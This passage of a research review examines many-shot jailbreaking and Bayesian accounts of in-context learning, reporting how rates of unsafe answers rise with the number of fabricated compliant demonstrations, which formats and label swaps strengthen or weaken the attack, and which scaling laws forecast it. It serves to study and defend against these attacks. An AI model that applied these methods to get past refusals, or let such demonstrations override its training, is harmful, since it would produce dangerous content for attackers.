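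Bayes' rule predicts exactly how much advice should change a model's confidence. If a model is 80% sure and an adviser with 70% accuracy disagrees, the model's log-odds should fall by 0.85, from 1.39 to 0.54, leaving it 63% sure. If the adviser agrees, they should rise by 0.85. Kumaran and colleagues instead found two patterns that no fixed weight per source can explain. Opposing advice had a much larger effect than supporting advice, and a model was less likely to change its earlier answer when it could see it, although the answer contained no new information. Gemma 3's 12-billion-parameter version changed its answer in 13.1% of trials when the earlier answer was visible and 32.5% when it was hidden.

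Xie and Alanwar tried to predict how a model combines a stored prior with new evidence. They recoloured objects in photographs, producing purple bananas and green stop signs, and asked models about the colour, either naming the object or calling it just "the object". When the question named the object, the probability that the model reported the colour shown fell by 0.04 to 0.09. In five of the six models, the relative influence of the usual colour grew as the researchers removed colour from the picture. This is expected if a model relies more on its prior when the evidence weakens.

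Xie and Alanwar's numerical prediction failed, however. They combined each model's answer to "What color is a banana?" with its answer about the unnamed object, and checked the method on things with no usual colour, such as cars. The prior should make no difference there, but the predicted probabilities were still off by as much as 0.32, so they dropped the comparison with an ideal observer. The prior measured with one question may not be the prior the model uses in another. Forecasting a model's behaviour in a longer prompt from how strongly it refuses a plain request would face the same difficulty.

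Studies of models' internals have not settled this question either. Researchers have found directions in a model's activations along which editing switches its answer between context and memory. But *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?* (2026) points out that these results leave open whether an unedited model uses those directions to choose.

### Sources with a track record

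*What Counts as Evidence?* (Zhang, Jiang and Lu, 2026) provides the clearest test of sensitivity to reliability. In its scenarios, two sources disagree about something, such as where an object is. One source was right in seven of its eight earlier reports and the other in four of eight, which is no better than chance. The test then swaps the two records and keeps everything else the same.

Taken at face value, a report from the better source has a Bayes factor of 7 and a report from the other has one of 1. An ideal observer that always picks the more likely answer would side with the better source every time, so the swap should change its choices by 100 percentage points. If it instead chose each answer with a probability equal to that answer's chance of being true, the swap should change its choices by 75 points. The table shows six of the 13 models.

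| Model | Correctly identifies the better source | Change in choices after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100 points |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100% | 88 points |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6 points |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0 points |

All six models could tell which source had the better record when asked directly, so an inability to identify it doesn't explain the differences. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 responded instead to whether the reports came from independent observations, which shifted their choices by 70 and 55 points, respectively.

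Qwen3.5-27B's weights also depended on how the prompt presented the evidence. Restating the relevant facts at the end of the prompt raised the effect of the swap from 1 point to 26, and organising them in a ledger with an explicit rule for weighing evidence raised it to 64. The effect on the 9-billion-parameter version never exceeded 1 point. Barua and colleagues found that weights were stable across different kinds of noise, but they kept the form of the prompt fixed, so weights fitted with one prompt may not hold for another.

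Repetition can also mislead a model about how much evidence it has. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open-weight models, mostly from 2024 and early 2025, conflicting tables about fictional people and places. The models generally favoured government sources, then newspapers, then individuals and social media users. Showing the social media user's table twice reversed the preference, shifting it by an average of 30 points. The shift was 34 points when the second copy was attributed to a different user, but only 6 when two users shared a single copy, so most of the effect came from the repeated text.

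A newer model, Qwen3.5-27B, did better in Zhang and colleagues' scenarios. Repeating a report changed its choices by 2 points, while attributing two reports to separate observations instead of a shared one changed them by 59. The tasks differ too much to compare the results directly, but models evidently don't always overcount repeated text.

### From facts to refusals

No known experiment varies the reliability of in-context evidence and measures the effect on a safety disposition. Such an experiment could give a model the same claim about a user's authorisation from sources with different track records, then measure how the log-odds of refusal change.

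The closest evidence comes from a study of deception, *Beyond Belief* (Kanaan, Lee and colleagues, 2026), which showed five models false notices asking for payments, passwords or schedule changes. Each model rated a notice's credibility from 1 to 7, then received a user's request to act on it, with simulated tools available. Even when a model had rated the notice 3 or below, it carried out the harmful action in 27% to 99% of cases. Adding obvious signs of a scam lowered the ratings but didn't reliably prevent the action. When models weren't asked for a rating first, the rate of harmful actions rose by an average of 15 percentage points.

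A warning about misinformation cut Gemini 3.6 Flash's harmful actions from 29% to 7%, but also cut its legitimate actions from 89% to 48%. These are falls of 1.7 and 2.2 in log-odds. The warning seems to have made the model less willing to act on any notice, much as a lower prior would, but no better at acting only on the good ones. These models were being fooled into causing harm, which is a different failure from complying with a request they would recognise as harmful and normally refuse.

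Two studies of attacks removed signs of credibility from prompts. *LLMs are Vulnerable to Malicious Prompts Disguised as Scientific Language* (2025) reports that GPT-4o produced less biased text when summaries of scientific papers lacked author names or venues. *Dressed in Authority* (2026) found that removing visual signs of authority from images substantially reduced attack success. Both effects are in the direction the theory predicts, but neither study measured the reliability the model assigned to the source, so they can't test whether the effects are the predicted size.

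The factual experiments suggest a first guess at the rule, which is that contributions may add on the log-odds scale, but with weights that need fitting. In the earlier example of a model with prior log-odds of −6, a set of examples worth 2 and a cover story worth 3, simple addition predicted 27% compliance. If both cues had a weight of 0.6 when combined, the log-odds would be −3 and the rate 4.7%. The rate would be the same if only the stronger cue counted, so testing a single combination of cues could not distinguish the two rules.

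The rule also may not transfer to well-trained refusals. In Barua and colleagues' data, the prior averaged within 0.7 of zero for every model and set of questions, but a well-trained refusal could start with a prior of −6 or −9.

It is also less clear what evidence should change when a model is deciding whether to answer a request. A reliable report about the sky bears directly on a question about the sky, but a reliable report that a user is a nurse may or may not bear on whether to answer. If a request is too dangerous to answer for anyone, the model should give the report no weight, however reliable it is. A model that ignored the report would then be behaving correctly, but it would fail a simple test of whether it gives more weight to more reliable evidence.

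A model can represent a request as harmful and still comply. *Why Do LLMs Help with Scientific Misconduct Requests* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which attacks weakened the internal signals associated with refusal but left the model's representation of harmfulness in place. A theory of how models weigh evidence about a request would not by itself predict this failure.

Demonstrations of unsafe answers usually come with no source or track record whose reliability an experimenter could vary. Researchers have mostly varied the number of demonstrations.

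## How does unsafe behaviour grow with the number of demonstrations?

In the first systematic measurements, made in 2024, the rate of unsafe answers stayed near zero for the first few demonstrations, then rose for as long as the researchers kept adding more. Newer models have since replaced the models tested then. Some of them show the same rise, some stay near 10% even after hundreds of demonstrations, and a few show no rise at the lengths researchers have tried.

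### The 2024 measurements

Anil and colleagues worked mainly with Claude 2.0. Each prompt contained a made-up conversation in which an assistant misbehaved in every reply, followed by the test question. They used three kinds of task. The first consisted of malicious requests for help with things like deception or illegal goods. The second used yes-or-no personality questions to test for psychopathy and four other traits, such as narcissism. In the third, the questions were innocent, and the assistant in the demonstrations answered them with insults.

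Besides the NLL of prewritten harmful answers, they measured how often sampled answers were harmful. For malicious requests, Claude 2.0 itself judged the answers, and it agreed with human labels on about 98% of 2,000 test examples. The table gives the rates of harmful answers for four kinds of malicious request.

| Demonstrations | Violence or hate | Deception | Discrimination | Illegal or regulated goods |
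|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0.4% | 0.8% | 0% |
| 8 | 0.4% | 1.2% | 0.8% | 0% |
| 16 | 0% | 5.9% | 2.0% | 0.4% |
| 32 | 3.9% | 18.4% | 8.2% | 11.7% |
| 64 | 13.7% | 36.7% | 33.2% | 31.3% |
| 128 | 28.9% | 51.2% | 64.5% | 39.8% |
| 205 | 39.1% | 72.7% | 67.6% | 57.4% |

Anil and colleagues sum up their results as no effect at 5 demonstrations and a consistent effect at 256, but the number needed depended heavily on the task. The crossover point, N\*, is the number of demonstrations at which the log-odds of an unsafe answer reach zero. It was about 128 for deception, between 64 and 128 for discrimination, and between 128 and 205 for illegal goods. Requests involving violence or hate had not reached it at 205. The rate of insulting responses passed 50% after about 8 demonstrations and 90% after 256. For malicious requests, the rate of unsafe answers had not levelled off even in the longest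 prompts, which ran to nearly 70,000 tokens.

The researchers also tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 (70B) and Mistral 7B on the personality questions. All five models gave the psychopathic answer almost every time once the prompt contained more than about 128 demonstrations. This comparison covered the most developers, but its task was the furthest from real harm.

Another part of the team repeated the attack on Claude 2.0 with its own code and 200 requests from HarmBench, a public benchmark of harmful behaviour. With 128 demonstrations, 31% of the attacks succeeded, compared with 2% for the best earlier method on that benchmark.

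In log-odds, the deception rate rose by 1.7 between 8 and 16 demonstrations, or about 0.2 per demonstration. Between 64 and 128 it rose by only 0.6, or less than 0.01 per demonstration. The first gain is a rough estimate because the percentages are multiples of 1/256, which means the rate at 8 demonstrations is based on just three unsafe answers. If the demonstrations were independent evidence of equal strength, each would add the same amount, so the simplest Bayesian model, which sums the evidence, does not fit these results. However, averaging across requests could explain part of the slowdown. If some requests need only a few demonstrations to produce unsafe answers and others need many, the average curve will be shallower than the curves for individual requests.

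### The power law

The NLL of harmful answers followed the same formula on all three tasks:

average NLL after *n* demonstrations = C·n^(−α) + K

K is the floor, which the NLL never falls below, however many demonstrations the prompt contains. C is the NLL's distance above the floor after one demonstration. The exponent, α, is the speed of learning. Each doubling of *n* multiplies the distance above the floor by 2^(−α), so with an exponent of 0.5, doubling the demonstrations cuts that distance by 29% and quadrupling them halves it. The formula gives infinity at *n* = 0, so it cannot describe how the model behaves with no demonstrations.

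If K is zero, taking logarithms gives ln(NLL) = ln C − α·ln *n*. On a graph with logarithmic axes, this is a straight line with slope −α and intercept ln C. If K is above zero, the line flattens as it approaches the floor. On the personality questions, the results for all five models followed a straight line once there were enough demonstrations.

An invented example shows how much the three numbers matter. Suppose three models each have a 1.8% chance of giving the unwanted answer to a yes/no question after one demonstration, which is an NLL of 4. They differ only in what happens next:

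| Demonstrations | Model X: C = 4, α = 0.5, K = 0 | Model Y: C = 4, α = 0.25, K = 0 | Model Z: C = 3.2, α = 0.5, K = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8% | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| 4 | 14% | 6% | 9% |
| 16 | 37% | 14% | 20% |
| 64 | 61% | 24% | 30% |
| 256 | 78% | 37% | 37% |

Even chances correspond to an NLL of ln 2, or 0.69. Setting the formula equal to that and solving for *n* gives

N\* = (C / (0.69 − K))^(1/α)

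Model X crosses over at about 33 demonstrations and model Y at about 1,100. With no floor, halving the exponent squares the crossover point N\*. Model Z never crosses over, because a floor of 0.8 limits the unwanted answer to 45%. Models Y and Z have the same rate at 256 demonstrations, so a forecaster could tell only from the modest differences in the intermediate rows that Y will pass 50% and Z won't.

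The NLL shows a trend while harmful answers are still too rare to appear in samples, and measuring it takes little compute. A model's probability for each answer depends only on the text before it, so one pass over a prompt with 100 demonstrations gives 100 measurements, one for each prompt length. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025) uses the same measure, from 0 to 48 shots, to check whether fine-tuning against the attack has worked.

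Turning an NLL curve into a rate of unsafe answers is harder. The prewritten answers to the malicious requests were long, and their NLLs were still in the hundreds at 64 demonstrations, even though about a third of Claude 2.0's sampled answers on three of the four topics were unsafe at that point. So the formula for N\* above works for a yes/no question but not for a long answer.

Even with yes/no answers, averaging the negative log-likelihood (NLL) over questions can understate how often the model gives the unwanted answer. If the unwanted answer has a 90% chance on half of the questions and a 1% chance on the other half, the average rate is 45.5%. The average NLL is 2.36, which would correspond to a rate of only 9.5% if the chance were the same on every question.

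### Why a power law?

Anil and colleagues found the same kind of curve on harmless tasks. They tested the base model behind Claude 2.0 on six sets of ordinary questions, covering topics such as logic, trivia and common sense, and the NLL of the target answers again fell as a power law in the number of examples. They take this as some evidence that a model learns from unsafe demonstrations the same way it learns from any others. If so, it may be difficult to stop a model from learning from unsafe demonstrations without also damaging its ability to learn from harmless ones. But many different processes produce power laws, so the similarity between the curves is only weak evidence that the same mechanism is behind them.

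Anil and colleagues also worked out how attention could produce such a curve. Attention heads are the components of a language model that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. In their simplified model, the early layers store a summary of each demonstration at its last token. One head then averages these summaries and passes the result to the final question, and the later layers turn it into an answer.

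Each demonstration is a noisy sample of the task, so the average of *n* demonstrations has a variance proportional to 1/*n*. Errors in opposite directions cancel to a first approximation, leaving a gap between the expected success rate and its limit that is proportional to the variance. The gap therefore shrinks as 1/*n*, a power law with an exponent of 1.

A second argument gives the same exponent. Attention heads always give some weight to the marker at the start of the text, and that share shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/*n* as more demonstrations draw attention away from the marker.

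This account predicts the right kind of curve, but with a fixed exponent, whereas the measured exponents differed between models. Anil and colleagues left testing the mechanism to future work.

*Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined the activations of two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, as more demonstrations were added before the same harmful request. With one demonstration, the activations lay among those of other harmful requests. They moved further from these with 2, 4 and 8 demonstrations, and with 16 they lay on the side of harmless requests.

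Chen and colleagues interpret the drift as equivalent to temporarily fine-tuning the model on the demonstrations. But their derivation averages the demonstrations' effects instead of summing them, so it doesn't by itself explain why more demonstrations should increase the drift.

### Model size

Within the Claude 2.0 family, larger models tended to have larger exponents and so to need fewer demonstrations to reach a given rate. Anil and colleagues suggest that this is because larger models tend to be better at learning from context in general. The pattern didn't hold throughout their data, however. In an older family of models with up to 52 billion parameters, they could fit two harmless tasks, TruthfulQA and the mathematics set GSM8K, with a single exponent for every size, and only the floor changed with size.

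*Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting* (Zhang, Mistry and colleagues, 2026) provides newer figures for models that accept both text and images. The table gives the rate of unsafe answers with text demonstrations only, and the last column converts the change to log-odds.

| Model | No demonstrations | 12 demonstrations | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 37.0% | 71.6% | 1.5 |
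| Qwen3-VL-4B | 29.6% | 63.1% | 1.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 21.5% | 61.7% | 1.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 20.8% | 60.3% | 1.8 |
| Kimi-VL | 21.6% | 61.7% | 1.8 |
| Gemini 3.5 | 19.3% | 50.5% | 1.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 10.8% | 46.9% | 2.0 |

The larger Qwen models started with a lower rate of unsafe answers than the smaller ones, and their rate stayed lower at every number of demonstrations. The demonstrations affected the two larger models slightly more than the two smaller ones, so greater size made the models more likely to refuse at first without making each demonstration less effective. The lower rates therefore only appear to contradict the 2024 result.

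### Format

Anil and colleagues also tested different speaker labels on the insult task. They swapped the user and assistant labels, translated them into another language, or replaced them with "Question" and "Answer". Each change shifted the power law's intercept substantially but left its slope almost unchanged. These changes seemed to make the attack more effective, possibly because safety training had used only the standard labels.

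Claude 2.0's activations suggest why the slope persisted. The researchers found the direction in the activations that separates the user label from the assistant label, then replaced both labels with unrelated words. Over the first few exchanges, the activations for the new words aligned with the roles they stood for, so the model had learned the format from the prompt as well as the behaviour.

Zhang and colleagues found that spreading eight text demonstrations over separate conversation turns, rather than putting them all in one message, reduced Qwen3-VL-8B's rate of unsafe answers only modestly, from 53.1% to 47.1%.

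Other changes of presentation can almost eliminate the effect. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave Gemini 3.1 Pro eight pieces of reckless financial or sporting advice, then asked it about other subjects. About 30% of its answers were misaligned when the advice appeared as an assistant's replies to users, compared with less than 1% when the same advice appeared as excerpts from documents.

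The rate was also near zero when the prompt kept the question-and-answer layout but labelled the pairs as bad examples. So the layout mattered much less than whether the prompt presented the advice as behaviour to continue. This comparison used a fixed number of examples, so it can't show whether the document format changes the intercept, the slope or both.

### Newer models

Bigelow and colleagues reproduced the sharp rise on the same personality questions, with unwanted answers approaching 100% within 128 examples. But they chose those questions because they expected that result, so their data are better evidence for the shape of the curve than for how often such a rise occurs.

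On harmful requests, the newer curves vary much more. Chen and colleagues tested four models with 32 to 256 demonstrations. Llama-3.1-8B peaked at 63.5% with 64 demonstrations, and Qwen2.5-7B climbed steadily from 22.0% to 39.5%. Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 also became less safe as the prompt grew, but reached only 10.7% and 12.1% with 256 demonstrations.

GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro had rates of about 10% in the same study, but it is unclear how many demonstrations that took. Chen and colleagues label these results as 32-shot, yet the same set includes a rate of 63.5% for Llama-3.1-8B, which they elsewhere report as its 64-shot rate.

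The early reasoning models o1-preview and o1-mini were also fairly resistant to many-shot attacks. OpenAI's *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025) reports that these attacks succeeded less than 5% of the time on one set of misuse prompts and up to 25% on another. Longer attacks still succeeded more often than shorter ones.

By comparison, Zhang and colleagues' rate of 46.9% for GPT-5.4 after only 12 demonstrations looks surprisingly high. However, they altered the text of the demonstrations to make them more effective, and GPT-5.4 started from a much higher rate, 10.8% with no demonstrations, whereas Claude 2.0 was below 1% with one. The slowdown is visible even over this short range, as the first four demonstrations raised GPT-5.4's log-odds by 1.2 and the next eight raised them by only 0.8 in total.

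In most of these experiments, adding demonstrations also makes the prompt longer, so the effect of their number is hard to separate from the effect of length. Kim, Lee and colleagues separated the two for Llama 3.1, Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.5 in *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?* (2025). They built prompts of up to 128,000 tokens from short or long demonstrations, so that prompts of the same length could contain 128, 512 or 2,048 demonstrations. The success of the attack depended mainly on length. Harmless question-and-answer pairs worked about as well as harmful ones, and better on the Llama models, while meaningless filler text also worked.

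Most of those prompts opened with an instruction to misbehave, so the filler may have helped that instruction succeed instead of teaching the model anything. With the instruction, the attack success rate was high at 512 to 1,024 tokens, fell as the prompt grew, and rose again near the maximum length. Without it, attacks mostly failed until the prompt was close to the maximum length.

Kim and colleagues also tested the base version of Llama-3.1-8B and found that harmful demonstrations worked better than harmless ones, as in-context learning would predict. Length also can't fully explain the results for Claude 2.0, because long lists of demonstrations failed when they all came from one unrelated topic.

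Several recent models show no rise in misaligned answers on Liu and colleagues' test. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 gave no more misaligned answers after reckless demonstrations than after documents containing the same advice. A group of open Qwen and Mistral models showed no consistent difference even with 128 demonstrations, and mostly refused or became incoherent.

This test measures whether bad behaviour spreads to unrelated questions, not whether the model will answer a harmful request, so the results don't show that GPT-5.5 would resist the attack that affected GPT-5.4. None of the studies of newer models covers the GPT-6 or Claude Fable families.

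In Gemini 3.1 Pro, which was susceptible, the effect of the financial advice was strongest at two to eight examples and weakened in longer prompts, as refusals became more common. An observer performing causal inference could show this reversal if a long run of reckless answers began to look contrived. Training the model to recognise long lists of bad examples as an attack could also cause it. The power law C·n^(−α) + K cannot describe the reversal, because it only falls as *n* grows.

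## Which formula best forecasts the curve?

Suppose a model gives unsafe answers to 1% of requests after 4 demonstrations and to 2% after 8. If each further demonstration adds a fixed amount to the log-odds of an unsafe answer, the rate will reach 50% at about 30 demonstrations. If each doubling of their number adds a fixed amount instead, it will reach 50% at about 370. Both formulas fit the two measurements exactly, so the difference between the forecasts comes from the choice of formula.

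No formula has proved clearly best. In a test on small models trained on artificial data, a formula derived from Bayes' rule made the best forecasts from very short prompts. On real models, the main candidates fit about equally well, but researchers fitted them to the whole of each curve, so the results don't show which formula would best forecast behavior on long prompts from behavior on short ones.

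### The Bayesian scaling law

*Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* (Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues, 2024) assumes that a model is unsure which of several tasks the examples in its prompt come from. Each task has a prior probability, ρ, and gives each example a probability, P. Two tasks are enough to describe an override. In one, the assistant answers harmful requests, and the next answer is unsafe with probability P₊. In the other, it usually refuses, and that probability is lower, P₋.

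The law treats the examples as independent and identical, so Bayes' rule multiplies each task's prior by its P once per example. After *n* unsafe examples, the odds of the first task against the second are

(ρ₊/ρ₋) × (P₊/P₋)^n

Taking logarithms gives

log-odds of the first task = b + n·ln(P₊/P₋), where b = ln(ρ₊/ρ₋)

This is the sum from cue combination again, with every example a cue of the same strength. The chance that the next answer is unsafe is the average of P₊ and P₋, weighted by how probable each task has become:

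P(next answer unsafe) = (ρ₊·P₊^(n+1) + ρ₋·P₋^(n+1)) / (ρ₊·P₊^n + ρ₋·P₋^n)

Real examples contain many tokens and vary in how informative they are, so Arora and colleagues multiply *n* by an efficiency coefficient, κ, the number of Bayesian updates one shot is equivalent to.

For example, if P₊ = 0.9, P₋ = 0.3 and κ = 1, each shot triples the odds, which adds 1.1 to the log-odds. A prior of one in a thousand corresponds to log-odds of −6.9, so the two tasks become equally likely after about 6.3 shots. With a prior of one in a million, this takes about 12.6 shots.

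| Shots | Unsafe task, prior 1 in 1,000 | Rate of unsafe answers | Unsafe task, prior 1 in 1,000,000 | Rate of unsafe answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 30% | 0.0001% | 30% |
| 3 | 2.6% | 32% | 0.003% | 30% |
| 6 | 42% | 55% | 0.07% | 30% |
| 9 | 95% | 87% | 1.9% | 31% |
| 12 | 99.8% | 90% | 35% | 51% |
| 15 | over 99.9% | 90% | 93% | 86% |

Making the prior a thousand times smaller delays the change by only 6.3 shots, because the number of shots depends on the prior's logarithm.

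The rate of unsafe answers passes 50% at 5.7 shots, which is the crossover point, N\*. The tasks become equally likely slightly later, at 6.3 shots, where the rate is 60%, halfway between 30% and 90%. If P₊ were below 0.5, the rate would never reach 50%, however probable the unsafe task became.

A starting rate of 30% is far too high for a well-trained model. With a more realistic P₋ of 0.001, a single unsafe example would multiply the odds by 900, enough to overcome a prior of one in a thousand. Real models need far more than one example, so κ has to be small. When Arora and colleagues fitted the law to the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on harmful requests, κ was 0.035, which means about 29 shots counted as one update. On a set of logic questions, the same model's κ was 1.5. The law doesn't explain this difference, so κ has to be measured separately for each kind of task.

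The start of a curve also can't determine all these numbers. While the unsafe task is still improbable, the rate exceeds P₋ by roughly

(P₊ − P₋) × (ρ₊/ρ₋) × (P₊/P₋)^(κn)

Early measurements show how fast this quantity grows and how large it was at the start. They can't distinguish a high ceiling with a small prior from a low ceiling with a larger prior, although only the first may lead to an override.

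### The rival formulas

Arora and colleagues compared their law with three others, which describe the NLL of the next example.

| Law | Formula | Numbers to fit per curve |
|---|---|---|
| Power | C·n^(−α) + K | 3 |
| Bounded power | C·(1 + n/n₀)^(−α) + K | 4 |
| Logistic | C / (1 + (n/n₀)^α) + K | 4 |
| Bayesian | the probability above, with κn for n | 3, plus a shared κ |

Anil and colleagues used the power law and also proposed the bounded version, which avoids an infinite NLL at zero shots. The bounded curve starts at C + K and stays nearly flat until *n* approaches n₀. Arora and colleagues added the logistic law, which behaves similarly and is S-shaped when plotted against the logarithm of *n*. Bigelow and colleagues later proposed a formula, not included in this comparison, that keeps the Bayesian sum but has the evidence grow as n^(1−δ), so each further shot adds less evidence.

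### Forecasts on artificial data

To test forecasting, Arora and colleagues generated text from five random processes and trained small models (22 to 114 million parameters) on it. Each prompt contained many short sequences from one of the five processes. The researchers recorded how much probability the model gave to the correct last symbol of each sequence. They then fitted every formula to the first part of the curve and measured its error on the rest, as a fraction of the average probability. The table averages their results over five model sizes.

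| Part of the curve used for fitting | Bayesian | Power | Logistic | Bounded power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 5% | 0.049 | 0.062 | 0.081 | 0.114 |
| First 10% | 0.044 | 0.042 | 0.061 | 0.057 |
| First 20% | 0.035 | 0.034 | 0.035 | 0.036 |
| First 50% | 0.029 | 0.029 | 0.029 | 0.029 |

With only 5% of the curve available, the Bayesian law forecasts clearly better than the others. The power law matches it at 10%, and at 20% the choice of formula hardly matters. The two laws with an extra parameter to fit forecast worst when data is limited. The ranking at 5% was the same in a second set of models, which were trained for equal numbers of steps instead of with equal amounts of compute.

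The version tested here is simplified. The full Bayesian law has a separate probability for every pair of tasks, so it needs 31 numbers for five tasks, compared with 16 in the simplified version. The full law fitted complete curves about as well as any formula, but its error when forecasting from the first 5% was 0.182, the worst of all. Both versions are Bayesian, but the full law had too many numbers for the early data to determine.

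This test also suits the Bayesian law unusually well, because the training data came from a handful of separate tasks and every example in a prompt came from one of them. The fitted priors were roughly equal, which is correct because each task had produced an equal share of the text. Nobody knows what the corresponding list of tasks would be for a chatbot.

### Fits to real models

Arora and colleagues tested the laws on seven real models, all instruction-tuned versions of Gemma and Llama from 2024, with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. They filled each model's context window with examples from six datasets: two of reasoning questions, three of the yes-or-no personality questions, and one of harmful requests with compliant answers. The average errors were 0.160 for the logistic law, 0.163 for the Bayesian law, 0.164 for the bounded power law and 0.168 for the power law. The logistic law's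 small lead over the Bayesian law was statistically significant, but most of the other differences were not.

These numbers show that four quite different formulas can describe the same curves. The researchers fitted each formula to the whole curve here, so they didn't test whether any of them can forecast. Arora and colleagues write that the Bayesian approach seems better at extrapolating from a few shots, but their evidence for that comes from the artificial data.

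The averages also combine very different results. On the personality questions, the Bayesian law's errors ranged from 0.008 to 0.109. On harmful requests, they ranged from 0.19 for Llama 3.1 8B to 1.21 for Gemma 2B, where the typical error was larger than the average probability. The other three formulas were just as far off for Gemma 2B. Part of the error may be variation between individual requests, which no single curve can capture. The formulas differed much only on Gemma 7B, where the errors were 0.42 for the Bayesian and logistic laws and 0.58 and 0.63 for the two power laws.

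Even a good fit on the harmful requests would not have been enough to predict harm. Arora and colleagues measured the probability of the three-word opening that every compliant answer in the prompt shared, and a model can copy that opening without complying with the request.

### Are language models Bayesian?

A formula derived from Bayes' rule can fit a model that does nothing like Bayesian inference. *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (Novikov, 2026) illustrates the general problem with a simple learner that meets situations at random and masters each one the first time it comes up. If all the situations are equally common, the chance of meeting an unfamiliar one falls exponentially. If a few are common and many are rare, it can fall as a power law. The learner works the same way in both cases, so the difference between the curves comes from how common each situation is.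 Arora and colleagues accept that the same problem applies to their own law, calling a Bayesian interpretation compatible with their results without claiming to have proved it.

*Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) tested the claim more directly, using the martingale property. Any Bayesian learner must have this property when the order of the data is irrelevant. It means that the learner can't learn anything, on average, from data it has made up. Suppose a medical trial has results for 50 of its 100 patients. A model could predict the next patient's outcome straight away, or first generate outcomes for some of the missing patients and then predict. Averaged over many generated continuations, the second prediction should match the first.

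The models dated from the period of Llama 2 and GPT-4. Most passed when given 50 coin flips and asked to generate 25 more, though GPT-4 sometimes failed. Failures were more frequent when the models generated 100 more. In the main test with numbers drawn from a bell curve, every model except GPT-3.5 failed clearly, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both failed with patient records written in words. Falck and colleagues concluded that in-context learning is not Bayesian.

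Some failure over long continuations is unsurprising, since a model that errs on 1% of steps will err at least once in 63% of 100-step continuations. Falck and colleagues raise this problem and kept most of their tests short because of it. A many-shot prompt doesn't rely on the model's own continuations, because the attacker writes the examples. Only the finding that the order of examples can matter when a Bayesian learner would ignore it carries over to many-shot prompts.

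Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that models are not exactly Bayesian and measure the gap as the number of extra bits needed to encode each new symbol using the model's probabilities instead of the ideal Bayesian ones. After 256 examples, Qwen2.5-7B needed 0.020 extra bits per symbol for random sequences drawn from two symbols and 0.039 for sequences drawn from four. Much of the sensitivity to order came from how the model encodes position, and this sensitivity disappeared in small models trained without position information.

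They also compared the models with a learner that only counts how often each symbol has appeared. The models' predictions were much closer to the Bayesian ones after one to four examples, but barely closer after 256. This is weaker evidence against counting than it seems, because pure counting gives an unseen symbol a probability of zero and so fails badly on short sequences. Adding one to every count fixes that problem, and the models were then about equally close to both sets of predictions.

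For safety, a small average excess loss in bits is not very reassuring. Suppose the Bayesian probability of an unsafe answer is 0.1% and the model's is 1%. The model's probability is ten times too high, a difference of 2.3 in log-odds, but the excess loss is only about 0.01 bits. That is half of what Chlon and colleagues measured for two symbols. They also mixed 1% of uniform guessing into those predictions, so no two-symbol probability they scored could be below 0.5%. Their results support treating models as roughly Bayesian in the middle of the probability scale, but don't show whether this holds for very low probabilities.

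How evidence accumulates matters more to a forecaster than order effects do. In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) gave small open models sequences of 100 coin flips in which the chance of heads dropped from 75% to 25% halfway through. The models' estimates broadly followed Bayes' rule, but older flips counted for less. In the best-fitting formula, each new flip multiplies the weight of all earlier flips by a constant factor. This factor ranged from 0.31 to 0.91, where 1 would mean perfect memory.

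Llama 3.1 8B's discount factor of 0.88 gives a hundred coin flips about as much weight as eight undiscounted ones. A model that discounted demonstrations this way would stop accumulating evidence after a few dozen, and its curve would level off, whereas the Bayesian scaling law adds the same amount of evidence for every demonstration. Claude 2.0's rate of unsafe answers was still climbing at 205 demonstrations, so it can't have been forgetting that strongly. The coin-flip task may have encouraged Llama's forgetting, since anyone who notices that a coin has changed should disregard the older flips.

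The models' priors were worse than their updating. All of the models favoured heads before seeing any flips, and the base models largely ignored a sentence stating the coin's true bias. Gupta and colleagues attribute most of the departures from Bayes' rule to these poor priors. A forecaster therefore has to measure a model's prior rather than infer it from a description in the prompt.

### Belief or copying?

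A rise in unsafe answers could also come from copying. Some attention heads, called induction heads, find the last time the current token appeared and raise the probability of whatever followed it. A long run of similar examples contains many sequences they can copy.

*Belief or Circuitry?* (Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues, 2026) tries to separate copying from inference in the base version of Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers arranged 16 words on a hidden map, either a grid or a ring, and generated long prompts by moving at random from each word to one of its neighbours. A model could predict the next word by working out the map or by copying earlier steps. When a prompt mixed steps from both maps equally, the researchers could recover each map from a separate direction in the model's activations. They argue that copying alone would have blended the two maps.

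They also replaced the activations at the last word of a ring prompt, at a late layer, with those from a grid prompt. This transferred 99% of the preference for grid neighbours, even for pairs that had never appeared together in the ring prompt. However, the grid prompt was about 1,400 words long and the grid has only 24 connections, so those pairs had almost certainly appeared together in the grid prompt. The transplanted activations might therefore have contained an answer the model had already copied.

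A second intervention recovered 45% of the preference by adding one general "grid instead of ring" direction to the activations. Random directions of the same size had almost no effect. Predictions about specific unseen pairs were much harder to shift this way, which suggests memory of particular steps matters too. Kowalyshyn and colleagues conclude that inference and copying operate in parallel.

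Their behavioural evidence for inference is that the model needed more context to adopt the grid, the more complicated map. In one condition, though, the fitted prior reached the limit they had set for it, so its size is uncertain.

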